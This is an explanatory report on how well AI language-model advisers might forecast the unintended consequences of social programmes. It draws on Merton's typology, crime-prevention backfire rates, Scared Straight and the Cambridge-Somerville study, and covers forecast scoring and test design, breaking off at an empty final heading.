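# Can AI advisers foresee the unintended consequences of social interventions?

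## What unintended consequences are and why they are hard to foresee

An unintended consequence is an effect that the people acting did not aim for. It can be good or bad. The best-known example of a good one is Adam Smith's "invisible hand", by which a butcher who seeks only a living also feeds the town. In public policy, the phrase usually refers to harm, as when a law or a social programme, such as a job-training scheme or a campaign against truancy, leaves the people it was meant to help worse off or changes something that nobody was watching.

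People have warned governments of such effects for centuries. In 1692 the philosopher John Locke urged the English Parliament to reject a bill cutting the maximum rate of interest from 6 to 4 percent. According to Rob Norton's entry in Econlib, an online economics library, Locke expected people to evade the cap at borrowers' expense, and credit to dry up where people obeyed it. Officials can now also consult an AI adviser, a language model asked to predict what a proposed policy or programme will do. Leam reported in *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (2026) that civil servants increasingly use language models to read and analyse policy documents, and they could easily ask them for forecasts too. How much such an adviser could help depends on why people fail to foresee effects.

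### Merton's sources of failed anticipation

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the first systematic explanation of unintended consequences in a 1936 article, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", which identified five sources.

The simplest cause is ignorance, because people act without knowing facts that affect the result. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, many coastal US states made tanker operators liable without limit. Royal Dutch/Shell then stopped using its own fleet of 46 tankers for American deliveries and began hiring independent ships instead. Oil specialists feared that other reputable shippers would also leave the trade and that firms with leaky ships and little insurance would replace them. Legislators writing such a law can't know how each shipping company will respond.

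Error is different because people have the facts but reason badly from them, often by assuming that things will go on as before. For example, a town that caps the price of plywood after a hurricane may assume that plywood will keep arriving, but the cap gives suppliers outside the region less reason to rush it in than the market price would.

Merton called the third source the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which someone wants the intended result so badly that they choose not to consider any other. A government set on saving steel jobs may impose import quotas without asking what its carmakers will then pay for steel. Basic values can have a similar effect without self-interest. People act because their principles require it, and the results may undermine those principles. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic of hard work and self-denial, which led to wealth that then eroded the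 ethic.

The last source is the self-defeating prediction, a public forecast that turns out false because people change their behaviour in response to it. Norton's example is the twentieth-century warnings that population growth would bring mass starvation, which helped spur the agricultural research that made starvation less likely. Merton described the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), using a parable in which a sound bank fails because enough depositors believe a rumour that it is failing. He observed that predictions about people, unlike those about the orbit of Halley's comet, can change the outcome because they become part of the situation people respond to.

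The tanker, plywood and steel cases come from Norton, though he does not sort them under Merton's headings. He writes as a critic of regulation, and some of his examples rest on economic reasoning, not measured effects. They call for some caution because, as the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out, opponents of all kinds of reform routinely argue that it will hurt the people it is meant to help.

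Mica found in *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (2015) that later sociologists accepted, extended or dropped Merton's list, mostly without reading one another. Her own version has six entries because she counts complexity separately from ignorance. The separation is useful, since an official may know every relevant fact about a programme and still be unable to work out how its parts will interact.

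### Unintended is not the same as unanticipated

Merton wrote about unanticipated consequences, meaning effects that the people acting did not expect. From the 1970s, social scientists increasingly wrote "unintended" instead, as though the two words were synonyms. The political scientist Frank de Zwart objected to this in *Unintended but not unanticipated consequences* (2015). A harm is unintended but anticipated when, for example, an official expects it without aiming at it and goes ahead because the main goal seems to justify it.

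One of Norton's examples shows how easily unintended consequences can be mistaken for unforeseen ones. Since 1962 the US Food and Drug Administration has required proof that a new drug is effective as well as safe. Norton argues that this delays each drug by years and that patients die in the meantime. His account leaves out the patients whom the rule spares from useless drugs. He classes the case under the immediacy of interest, as a kind of wilful ignorance, but then adds that regulators and legislators now foresee these harms and accept them. If so, the example no longer illustrates a failure to foresee consequences.

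The choice of word also affects who gets the blame. Calling an accepted harm "unintended" suggests that nobody foresaw it. *Unintended by Design*, a paper on how technology designers and scholars use the phrase "unintended consequences", argues that it serves to dismiss ethical and political concerns. An AI adviser could make such concerns harder to dismiss, because a department that reads a correct warning and proceeds anyway can't claim that the harm was unanticipated, even if it didn't intend it.

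### Backfire, side effects and second-order effects

A programme backfires when it worsens the outcome it was meant to improve. Scared Straight took teenagers on prison visits to frighten them away from crime, but the visits led to more offending. Locke was also forecasting a backfire when he predicted that a law meant to make borrowing cheaper would make it more expensive.

A side effect is a change, good or bad, in an outcome other than the target. US Social Security has reduced poverty among old people, as intended. Martin Feldstein and other economists maintain that it also leads workers to save less, because they expect a pension. Other economists dispute this, but the example shows how an evaluation can miss a side effect. Measuring only poverty among old people would show that the programme had succeeded, but not whether it had reduced saving.

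Second-order effects arise because people or institutions adapt to a programme's first effects. The term describes how an effect comes about, so a second-order effect can also be a backfire or a side effect. Shell, for example, adapted to the new liability laws by switching to hired ships. If the switch made spills more likely, as Norton thinks it probably did, the laws also backfired.

To predict a backfire, a forecaster may only need to know how similar programmes affected the same outcome. Side effects are harder to predict because the forecaster must first think of the right outcome to ask about. Predicting a second-order effect requires some idea of what shippers, landlords or parents will do once the rules change, and there may be no earlier case to consult.

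### Measuring effects and scoring forecasts

Suppose a city wants to know whether mentoring keeps teenagers out of trouble. It recruits 400 of them and runs a randomized trial, drawing lots to decide which 200 get a mentor. Because chance alone decides, the two groups start out alike on average, and any later difference between them comes from either the mentoring or the luck of the draw.

Within a year the police arrest 30 of the mentored teenagers (15 percent) and 20 of the others (10 percent). A treatment effect is the difference between what happened with the programme and what would have happened without it. We use the group without mentors to estimate what would have happened without the programme, so the estimated effect is a rise of 5 percentage points in the arrest rate. The programme appears to have backfired, although in groups this small a gap of ten arrests could easily be due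 to chance.

Arrests, test scores and days of absence are measured in different units, so researchers compare effects on them by dividing each effect by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individuals vary around the average. If test scores have an SD of 100 points and mentoring raises them by 10, the effect is 0.1 SD. If absences have an SD of 8 days and mentoring adds 2 days, the effect is 0.25 SD, so the side effect on attendance is larger than the gain in scores.

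A base rate is the share of comparable programmes that had a given outcome, such as backfiring. If 5 of 100 earlier mentoring programmes had raised arrests, the base rate would be 5 percent, and a forecaster who knew nothing else about a new programme should start with that estimate.

A language model's training data may also include the outcome it is asked to predict. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which that data contains little or nothing. A model with a cutoff of June 2025 may have been trained on the results of a trial published in 2024, so it may be recalling the result rather than predicting it. Leakage is any route by which a model learns the outcome it is supposed to predict.

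The Brier score measures the accuracy of a set of probability forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. An adviser that forecasts an 80 percent chance of backfire scores 0.04 if the programme backfires and 0.64 if it does not. An adviser that always forecasts 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

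*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models scored between 0.16 and 0.18, while the site's human forecasters did better, at 0.084. Many of the questions had resolved before the models were trained, so Spiro also calculated scores without the 27 percent that all three models had answered correctly with near-certainty. On the remaining questions, the models scored between 0.21 and 0.25, hardly better than answering 50 percent every time, while the humans scored 0.100. This filter is harsh because it removes only correct answers, some of which may have been real forecasting successes. Even so, the difference between the models' two sets of scores shows how much leakage could make a model look better than it is.

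An adviser is calibrated if events happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply. If a calibrated adviser gives each of 20 programmes a 10 percent chance of backfiring, about two of them will. An adviser could be calibrated by quoting the base rate for every programme, but that would not help anyone tell a dangerous programme from a safe one.

### What a well-read adviser could relieve

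Of Merton's sources of unintended consequences, a language model can help most with ignorance. It has been trained on more evaluations, from more countries and decades, than any official could read, and someone else has already written down much of what a given legislator does not know. Some of it is not written down anywhere. For example, before the liability laws passed, no document recorded how Shell would respond to them. Reading also helps less with complexity, which Mica adds to Merton's list, because a reader can know the parts of a programme without being able to work out how they interact.

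An AI adviser could also reduce error by checking arguments in which it has no stake. But language models learn from human writing, including its mistakes. Spiro compared the models' average errors by topic with those of human forecasters before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and found them closely correlated (0.87). The comparison covers only five topics and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it is only weak evidence that models inherit our errors.

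Consulting several models helps less than one would hope, because their errors tend to be similar. In Spiro's data, the three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because two forecasters who both say 50 percent make the same error however the event turns out, even if 50 percent was the best possible answer. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies of one model, trading forecasts in a simulated market, got 67.6 percent of questions right, while a single copy working alone got 70.2 percent. A standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), converts n forecasters with correlation r into an equivalent number of independent ones. With the measured correlation of 0.68, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.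 Ten models from different families, which have a lower correlation of 0.40, would be equivalent to about 2.2.

Interests and values are different because the problem lies with the client. A minister who cares only about steel jobs will ask the adviser only about steel jobs, and one who thinks a measure is right whatever its consequences has little use for a forecast. The client's judgement also affects the analysis before the model produces anything. Leam describes a study in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of Cambridge used AI to analyse 63 United Nations texts in four ways. They found no technical criterion for choosing among the four, and even the fully automated approach left people to interpret the results.

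A widely used adviser could make Merton's last source worse. Computer scientists study this problem as performative prediction, in which a prediction changes what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a lender that scores applicants by their finances. Applicants rearrange their finances to suit the score until it no longer works. The same can happen with social programmes. If an agency and the landlords it regulates can ask the same model the same question, the landlords can adapt to a rule before it takes effect.

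Researchers have long disputed whether forecasts can be accurate when they influence the events they predict. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that in economics they generally cannot, because a public forecast can make itself false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that calibrated forecasts can exist even when they influence events. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) showed that an algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently, but that they can be worthless.

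In his example, an event's true chance is always one percentage point above the published forecast when the forecast is 50 percent or lower, and one point below when it is higher, so no forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who picks at random between 50 percent and slightly more than 50 percent is right on average and passes very demanding tests of calibration, yet has a Brier score of about 0.25, practically the worst available. If the forecaster had said 0 percent, the true chance would have been 1 percent and the score 0.01. So where forecasts affect events, accuracy scores partly reward forecasters for pushing events towards certainty, in either direction.

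Warnings about social programmes have a similar problem. Suppose an adviser gives a mentoring scheme an 80 percent chance of backfiring, the city redesigns the scheme, and arrests fall. The forecast gets a bad score, 0.64, even though the advice may have been excellent.

It is less clear how strongly real people react to forecasts. In the experiments reported in *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021), election forecasts made people more certain of the result and less likely to vote. In the discussion under *about those claims that the election forecasts hurt the democrats in november* (2021), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, one participant accepted that polls can sway a primary with many similar candidates but doubted that they do much in a general election between two parties.

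Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested the effect of AI predictions in four experiments with 1,305 people. In the basic task, box A held one dollar. Box B held three dollars if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. Of 100 people who were falsely told that an AI had made a prediction, 41 took only box B and gave up the extra dollar, compared with 26 of 100 who were told that a random wheel had determined its contents.

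When other participants repeated the task over five rounds with unchanging predictions, their accuracy rose from 51 to 59 percent, which Naito and Shirado describe as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The rise came from people who the "AI" always predicted would take both boxes. They found box B empty every time, so they had an ordinary reason to start taking both. In a set of everyday scenarios, predictions by human experts influenced people somewhat more than predictions by AI, so the effect is not limited to machines. Because the predictions were about the participants' own choices, the finding would apply most directly to a programme whose participants learn what a model predicts they will do.

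*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that AI forecasts will have more social influence as they become more accurate, and calls for research into self-fulfilling forecasts. So far there is little direct evidence about this influence. Spiro examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, to test whether human forecasts had moved towards the models' predictions. They had, but the effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for human forecasts becoming more accurate as news came in. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, and practised forecasters are probably among the people least likely to defer to a chatbot.

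## How often social programmes backfire, and why

*When crime prevention harms* (Welsh and Rocque, 2014) estimates how often crime prevention programmes backfire. It draws on 15 systematic reviews from the Campbell Collaboration, a research network whose reviewers try to find every sound evaluation of a given kind of programme, published or not. The reviews covered 574 studies, which measured 645 effects on crime.

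Twenty-two of the effects were harmful, each from a different study, so programmes backfired in about one study in 26 (3.8 percent). Another 232 effects were beneficial, and the remaining 391 (61 percent) showed no clear difference either way. A programme is therefore much more likely to have no detectable effect than to do harm.

### How firm the base rate is

Welsh and Rocque counted an effect as harmful if people in the programme offended more than a comparison group and the difference was statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce one so large. If a study had several follow-ups, they used the latest. They looked only at crime, so their figure covers backfires but not side effects. Ten of the 22 studies also reported neutral or good effects on other outcomes, and Welsh and Rocque warn against calling a programme harmful because of one bad result.

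Some of the 22 harmful results are probably false alarms. Under the usual statistical test, a programme with no effect has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing harmful. If the 413 effects that were not beneficial all came from programmes that did nothing, about ten would appear harmful by chance. Also, only three of the 22 studies were randomized. In the other 19, the people in the programme may have been more likely to offend from the start than those they were compared with, although the evaluators tried to find a fair comparison group.

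The figure may also be too low. Small trials miss real harms. The imaginary mentoring scheme in the previous section would have counted as "no clear difference" even if mentoring had caused the extra arrests. Most evaluations stop after six or twelve months, so they cannot detect harm that takes years to appear. Of the 22 studies that found harm, 15 were dissertations or government reports that no journal or book publisher had printed, which suggests that even diligent reviewers miss other bad results.

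Welsh and Rocque say their review was not a full systematic one, and 3ie, an organisation that promotes the evaluation of development programmes, lists its confidence in the review as low. The evidence allows little more precision than "a few percent" for the share of programmes that do harm. Warnings are also hard to score when harm is this rare, because an adviser that never warned of anything would nearly always be right.

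The rate of harmful results varies widely by type of programme. Two of seven Scared Straight studies found harm, as did two of ten studies of "second responder" schemes, in which police visit a household again after a report of family violence. Harm also appeared in five of 32 studies of military-style boot camps, five of 154 studies of drug courts and one of 53 studies of school anti-bullying programmes. There were no harmful results in 230 studies of seven other kinds of programme, including cognitive-behavioural therapy for offenders, early parent training and mentoring.

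A forecaster should prefer these narrower rates to the overall one, but use them cautiously. Two harmful results out of seven are compatible with a true rate from about 4 to 71 percent. None of the 20 mentoring studies found harm, but the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, one of the best-known harmful programmes, was much like mentoring. It is not in Welsh and Rocque's sample because none of the 15 reviews included it.

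The 3.8 percent figure also does not cover housing, schooling or welfare, because it describes only programmes that try to change individual people's offending. Welsh and Rocque left out ten reviews of schemes aimed at places, such as city centres and housing estates. They do cite a 2002 review by Chudley Werch and Deborah Owen, which found 17 alcohol and drug prevention studies with harmful effects, many of which had good effects as well. That count cannot be used to calculate how often such programmes backfire, but it shows that the problem extends beyond crime.

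### Scared Straight

Men serving life sentences in a New Jersey prison began the programme in 1975. Groups of teenagers, some already in trouble with the law, visited the prison, where the inmates confronted them with lurid and sometimes exaggerated stories of rape and murder. A television documentary in 1979 reported that 16 of 17 young visitors had stayed out of trouble for the next three months. More than 30 other jurisdictions soon copied the idea. It was also very cheap, and one version in Maryland cost less than a dollar per teenager.

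The documentary had no comparison group. In the criminologist James Finckenauer's randomized trial of the New Jersey programme, 41 percent of the teenagers who visited committed a new offence within six months, against 11 percent of those who did not visit. The other 89 percent of those who did not visit kept out of trouble for twice as long as the documentary had checked, so its 94 percent success rate is roughly what one would expect without the programme.

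*Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) reviews nine trials of such prison visits from eight American states, dating from 1967 to 1992. Evaluators assigned young people to a visit or to no programme, at random in eight of the trials and alternately in the ninth. The review gives a total of 946 participants, but the trial sizes it lists add up to 1,106, a difference equal to the 160 boys in the Texas trial.

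Seven of the trials have data on how many participants reoffended, and the table lists them by date. The odds of reoffending are the number who reoffend divided by the number who don't. The odds ratio is the visitors' odds divided by the other participants' odds, so a ratio above 1 means the visitors were more likely to reoffend.

| Trial | Young people | Reoffended after a visit | Reoffended without one | Odds ratio |
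|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1967 | 60 | 43% | 17% | 3.75 |
| Illinois, 1979 | 161 | 17% | 12% | 1.51 |
| Michigan, 1979 | 227 | – | – | 1.05 |
| Virginia, 1981 | 80 | 41% | 39% | 1.09 |
| Texas, 1981 | 160 | 36–39% | 28% | 1.48 |
| New Jersey, 1982 | 82 | 41% | 11% | 5.45 |
| California, 1983 | 108 | 81% | 67% | 2.09 |

For the second Michigan trial, Petrosino and colleagues report average offence rates instead of percentages: 0.69 for the visitors and 0.47 for the others.

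All seven ratios are above 1, but only those from Michigan in 1967 and New Jersey are statistically significant on their own. These are the two trials that Welsh and Rocque counted as harmful. Petrosino and colleagues pooled the seven trials and found that a visit multiplied the odds of offending by 1.6 or 1.7, which would rarely happen by chance. If 30 out of 100 teenagers would have reoffended anyway, about 41 or 42 would do so after a visit. Counting significant results therefore classes five of the seven trials as "no clear difference", even though the seven together are good evidence of harm.

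Two of the trials had flaws, so Petrosino and colleagues repeated the calculation without them. In New Jersey, three of the eleven agencies that referred teenagers had not followed the random assignment. Leaving that trial out lowered the ratio to 1.47, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.03 to 2.11. In the 1979 Michigan trial, the evaluators had dropped teenagers who failed to turn up and did not report how many. Leaving that trial out raised the ratio to 1.96, and leaving both out gave 1.68. The conclusion holds in all three calculations, though only narrowly when the New Jersey trial alone is left out.

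Arnold Shapiro, who produced the documentary and later the television series *Beyond Scared Straight*, objects that the trials are old and the programme has changed. Petrosino and colleagues answer that the results did not improve between 1967 and 1983. That is true, but it doesn't show how well a version designed in 2011 works. Of the nine programmes tested, Mississippi's Project Aware, an educational session without confrontation, is the closest to a modern, gentler version. It made no significant difference. After a year, participants averaged 1.32 offences and the others 1.25.

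### What an adviser could have known in 1978

If an official had asked for a forecast in 1978, the year before the documentary, there would already have been one trial to draw on. In the 1960s, the Michigan Department of Corrections sent boys on two tours of a reformatory. Of these boys, 43 percent reoffended, compared with 17 percent of those who did not go. The department's internal report was very brief and gave the result little emphasis.

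Even an official who had found that report would have had reason to hesitate. The trial included only 60 boys, and the confidence interval for its odds ratio ran from 1.1, a slight harm, to 12.7, an enormous one. The report describes only tours, so inmates may not have confronted the boys at all. A reasonable forecaster would have put the chance of a backfire well above a few percent but far below certainty. By the end of 1979, two more trials had found slightly worse results for the visitors, but neither result was statistically significant. A confident prediction of harm wasn't justified until the New Jersey and California results of 1982 and 1983. A current language model was probably trained on accounts of all these trials, so "predicting" that Scared Straight would fail is little evidence of foresight.

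The evidence officials were most likely to have was misleading. In Illinois, the participants, parents and teachers who answered the evaluators' surveys unanimously supported the programme. In California, the visitors scored better than the comparison group on all eight measures of attitude, but more of them were arrested. According to Finckenauer and a colleague, California responded to the bad results by ending the evaluation and keeping the programme.

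### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

Scared Straight's failure can look obvious in hindsight because the programme was harsh and lasted only a few hours. That explanation doesn't fit the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which was kind and lasted for years. Grabosky notes in *Unintended Consequences of Crime Prevention* that the study made excellent theoretical sense and that both participants and administrators praised it.

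Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard physician and professor of social ethics, founded the study in 1935 to find out whether a steady adult friend could keep boys from becoming delinquent. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) describes how it worked. Psychologists rated 650 boys from working-class parts of two Massachusetts cities on 142 characteristics and sorted them into 325 pairs of similar boys. A coin toss then decided which boy in each pair would get a counsellor. From 1939 the counsellors saw their boys about twice a month, for five and a half years on average. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, encouraged them to go to church and summer camp, and advised their families. The other boys got no special help. In 1942 wartime shortages forced the organisers to drop 72 pairs, which left 506 boys.

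For a long time the programme seemed to have had no effect. Three years after it ended, 96 of the treated boys and 92 of the untreated boys had appeared in court. By 1956, 107 treated men and 95 untreated men had convictions for serious crimes. Neither difference was significant.

The criminologist Joan McCord traced the men again between 1975 and 1979, when their average age was about 47. Among those who had been convicted of a crime, treated men were more likely to have been convicted more than once. Treated men were also more likely to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, to suffer from stress-related disorders such as high blood pressure, to hold less prestigious jobs, and to have died before the age of 35.

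Because a coin toss decided which boys got counsellors, it is hard to blame these results on the kind of boys chosen, but the groups were not identical. Welsh and colleagues mention that Gottfredson (2010) found the untreated boys had started out slightly better off on 19 of 20 characteristics. Together, these small differences might explain part of the gap, but hardly a decline in so many areas of life.

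McCord first suggested that the counsellors had raised the boys' expectations. A boy used to an attentive adult and outings may have found ordinary life disappointing once the programme stopped. She found some support for this in the data, but later came to favour another explanation, the summer camps. Much of the harm seemed to be concentrated among boys who had gone to them, where they would have spent long hours together with little supervision. But the counsellors chose which boys went to camp, rather than assigning them at random. If they chose the more troublesome ones, those boys might have done worse anyway.

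In *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years*, Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019) re-examined early death among the 506 men, 446 of whom had died by then. They found no significant difference between the groups in deaths before 40, unnatural deaths, age at death or overall deaths, and concluded that the harmful effect on mortality seen in middle age had not persisted.

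That conclusion is weaker than it may sound. Nearly everyone in both groups had died, so the overall death rates were bound to converge. How soon the men died is more informative. At any given age, the treated men's risk of dying was 18 percent higher, with a confidence interval from 2 percent lower to 41 percent higher. The data are consistent with either no effect or moderate harm. They also cover only deaths. As of 2022, the researchers were still collecting evidence on whether the treated men had committed more crimes into old age.

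An adviser who was asked in 1939 whether this programme would backfire could therefore have been right or wrong, depending on when somebody checked the prediction. The answer was no in 1948 and 1956, yes in 1979, and uncertain for mortality after 2019.

### Theory failure

Theory failure occurs when the idea behind a programme is wrong. For Scared Straight to work, the visit had to make prison vivid, and the teenager had to believe that his own behaviour could land him there. His fear then had to last until the next temptation, perhaps weeks later, and outweigh the attractions of the offence, including his friends' admiration.

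If one step in its reasoning fails, the programme has no effect. To do harm, it must also make teenagers more likely to offend. Finckenauer suggested that the inmates may have seemed glamorous to impressionable teenagers, or that the teenagers may have taken the intimidation as a dare and offended to prove they weren't scared.

Welsh and Rocque consider theory failure very likely in this case because evaluators reported no trouble delivering the visits as planned. But the trials did not collect the evidence to show why the teenagers who visited offended more, so Finckenauer's explanation remains a guess. Evaluators of a similar programme in Oklahoma reasonably doubted all such explanations, because two hours in a prison may also be too short to corrupt a teenager if they are too short to reform one.

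Welsh and Rocque suspect that boot camps also rest partly on a bad theory, since drill and physical exercise have little to do with most reasons for reoffending. But some of the apparent harm may come from how the camps were evaluated. In certain studies of camps for juveniles, the comparison group received drug counselling and basic schooling while the boys in the camps exercised, so a camp could look harmful simply because the alternative was good.

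An adviser can look for theory failure before launch if it has a written account of how the programme is supposed to work. For each step, the adviser can ask what evidence supports it and what would happen if people reacted in the opposite way to the one expected. For Scared Straight, that would have meant asking how a teenager who wants to look tough responds to a stranger trying to frighten him. Trials of the same idea elsewhere are better evidence than such reasoning, even when they are small and obscure. The adviser also needs to know what people will get if the programme does not go ahead, because a treatment effect is measured relative to that alternative.

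### Implementation failure

Sometimes the idea is sound but the people running the programme carry it out badly. Welsh and Rocque think this explains why offending rose in five studies of drug courts, which steer offenders with drug problems into supervised treatment. Because drug courts reduced reoffending by an average of 12 percent across 154 studies, Welsh and Rocque infer that something must have gone wrong locally in those five cases. They apply the same reasoning to four studies in which drug treatment in prison did harm.

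This argument by elimination leaves out the possibility that the programmes did not cause the harm. Five of the 154 studies, or 3.2 percent, found harmful results, not far above the 2.5 percent expected by chance if the programmes had no effect. None of the five used random assignment. Welsh and Rocque acknowledge that the original reports don't describe how the courts operated in enough detail to settle the question.

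A programme that starts badly also need not cause harm. A drug court with no treatment places might have no more effect than an ordinary court. It could do worse if it supervised people more closely and for longer, because they would have more chances to break a rule and more officials would be watching for it. An evaluation that counted arrests or breaches would record this as more offending.

The warning signs of implementation failure are local problems, such as unfilled posts, untrained staff, a waiting list for treatment, caseloads too large for the promised supervision, and an agency's past struggles with similar work. Even a language model trained on every published study of drug courts may lack these details about a particular court, so the official asking for the forecast has to supply them. Without them, the adviser could at least give one probability of harm if the treatment places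 exist on opening day and another if they don't.

### Deviancy training

Deviancy training happens when young people reward each other's misconduct. For example, a programme might bring together several teenagers who have been in trouble. One of them brags about a theft, and the others laugh or look impressed. He and the others learn that such stories earn respect. Over time, some of them start to misbehave so that they have their own stories to tell, and they may go on doing so with the same friends after the programme ends. The adults in charge may deliver every planned activity faithfully and never notice, because the bragging happens between activities.

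McCord thought deviancy training was the most likely way for social programmes to cause harm. The best direct evidence comes from an after-school programme in which observers recorded 3,000 five-minute stretches of nearly 400 activities. Young people often responded approvingly to misconduct, and did so more in loosely organised activities. Gottfredson, one of the researchers, treats the mechanism as central to explaining how well-meant and well-run programmes do harm. The observations show that deviancy training occurs, but not how much crime it causes later.

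Bahr Weiss and other critics, whose objections Welsh and Rocque summarise, doubt that peer influence within programmes causes much harm. They argue that teenagers spend far more time with their friends than in any programme, so a few extra hours of bad company should add little. Welsh and Rocque's own data are ambiguous. All four harmful programmes for juveniles that they could classify worked with groups, which fits the theory, but so did many successful ones. Of 15 harmful programmes for adults, five worked with people one at a time, with no peers present.

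Labelling is a rival explanation in some of these cases. A boy whom a court or school singles out as a delinquent may come to see himself as one, and others may treat him like one. Researchers in Montréal found that boys who received more intensive supervision from the juvenile court committed more crime as adults, and they thought labelling and bad company could both be responsible. The court may also have supervised the most troubled boys most closely.

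Deviancy training is the easiest of these problems to spot in a plan, which usually states who will be together and for how long. An adviser should look for groups that mix serious offenders with boys who have barely been in trouble, and for long periods without a set activity or an adult present. The California prison visits put about 20 teenagers together at a time, so deviancy training may have contributed to those results too.

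A careful reader of Cabot's plans in 1939 could also have noticed the summer camps, but would have had little reason to worry about them. The study was the first randomized experiment in criminology, so there were no earlier trials to consult. McCord did not propose the camps as an explanation until decades after the boys had grown up.

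## Choosing historical cases and writing questions about them

Scared Straight and the Cambridge-Somerville study help explain how programmes go wrong, but they are poor first choices for testing an AI adviser. Both are famous because their results surprised people. An adviser that always predicted harm would do well on a test made of twenty such cases. If it gave each programme a 90 percent chance of backfiring, its Brier score would be 0.01, which is nearly perfect. On the 645 effects in Welsh and Rocque's review, of which 22 were harmful, the same forecasts would score about 0.78, far worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time.

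### Choosing cases by a rule

A tester can avoid this by setting a rule for choosing cases before looking at any results, and then keeping every case the rule selects, including the uninteresting ones. For example, the rule could be to use every trial in the Campbell Collaboration's crime prevention reviews. "Well-documented failures" would not work as a rule, because the tester would have to know the results to apply it. The rule should also suit the adviser's intended job, since a good record on crime prevention is little evidence of how well an adviser will do on housing.

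If a tester picked 60 of Welsh and Rocque's 645 effects at random, about 36 would show no clear difference, 22 would be beneficial and only two would be harmful. Two harmful cases are too few to learn much from, so the tester may prefer to take all 22 harmful effects and a random 66 of the other 623. This is valid as long as the analysis counts each of the 66 about 9.4 times, to restore the original proportions. Without that correction, a quarter of the cases would be harmful, and an adviser that predicts harm too often would again look better than it is.

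Reviews and registries have different gaps. A review covers only the finished studies its authors found. A registry is a public list where researchers describe a trial before they know its result, so a bad result can't keep a trial off the list. Bad results may still go unpublished, so a tester should report how many registered trials have no public result. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) drew cases from two registries and kept the 39 of 100 candidates whose results were recent enough and whose plans were detailed enough.

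### Warnings that proved false

The cases should include programmes that people said would backfire but did not. Such warnings are plentiful, because claiming that a reform will do the opposite of what its supporters intend is a standard argument in politics. Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, called this claim the perversity thesis. He distinguished it from the futility thesis, that a reform will change nothing important, and the jeopardy thesis, that it will endanger some earlier achievement. In this report's terms, the three theses are roughly forecasts of a backfire, a null result and a harmful side effect.

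Hirschman traced the perversity thesis through two centuries of opposition to the French Revolution, wider voting rights and the welfare state. Critics of the English Poor Laws, which supported the destitute, argued that relief encouraged idleness and so produced more poverty. The essayist Edward Bulwer-Lytton called the laws the "arch-creator of distress" in 1833. Parliament acted on the argument in 1834, when it confined relief to workhouses and made them harsh enough to deter applicants. According to Hirschman, the experience was so bitter that it discredited the argument for a long time. Charles Murray made much the same case against American welfare in 1984.

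Predictions that a policy will backfire are appealing partly because a plausible mechanism is nearly always available. A minimum wage makes labour more expensive, so employers hire less of it, and workers' total income may fall. Hirschman replied that higher pay might also make workers more productive, which could raise employment. Reasoning alone cannot show which effect will be larger. Computer simulation has not always helped. In 1971 Jay Forrester, a pioneer of the method, argued that the human mind could not interpret complex social systems and that programmes sometimes caused the exact reverse of the desired result. Hirschman found this more intimidating than convincing.

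He claimed that conservatives rely heavily on the perversity thesis and that real perverse effects are much rarer than the thesis implies. He did not count cases to support the second claim, though a backfire rate of a few percent in crime prevention is consistent with it. He also acknowledged that the left uses the argument when it is out of power. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) examines more recent disputes, including those over nudges (small changes in how officials present a choice), and similarly concludes that evidence sometimes supports the three theses but that they are often speculation.

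Language models learn from writing about social reform, in which people often predict that a reform will backfire. A model may predict a backfire for that reason, and a test would not reveal this unless it included cases where people warned of a backfire that didn't happen.

Payments for vaccination are a well-documented example. Critics warned that paying people would weaken their wish to protect others, make vaccines seem less safe and reduce trust, so that fewer people would get vaccinated once the payments stopped. *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences* (Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues, 2023) used surveys and official records of second doses to compare Swedes who had been randomly offered payment with others who had not. It found no harm to later vaccination, morals, trust or perceived safety, and its estimates were precise enough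 to reject even small harms.

*Incentives to Vaccinate* (Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, 2024) reports a further experiment, in which a guaranteed $20 raised uptake by 13 percentage points in the short run and 9 in the long run. The payments again did no damage to future vaccination, and they had a substantial positive side effect on participants' relatives.

The warning could still be right in other cases. *It Remains an Open Question Whether Financial Incentives for Vaccination Diminish Trust* points out that people already trusted the vaccines when the payments began. An offer of money for a newly approved vaccine might look more suspicious. The evidence therefore refutes the warning only for the people and period studied, so a test question has to specify both.

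### What a question must specify

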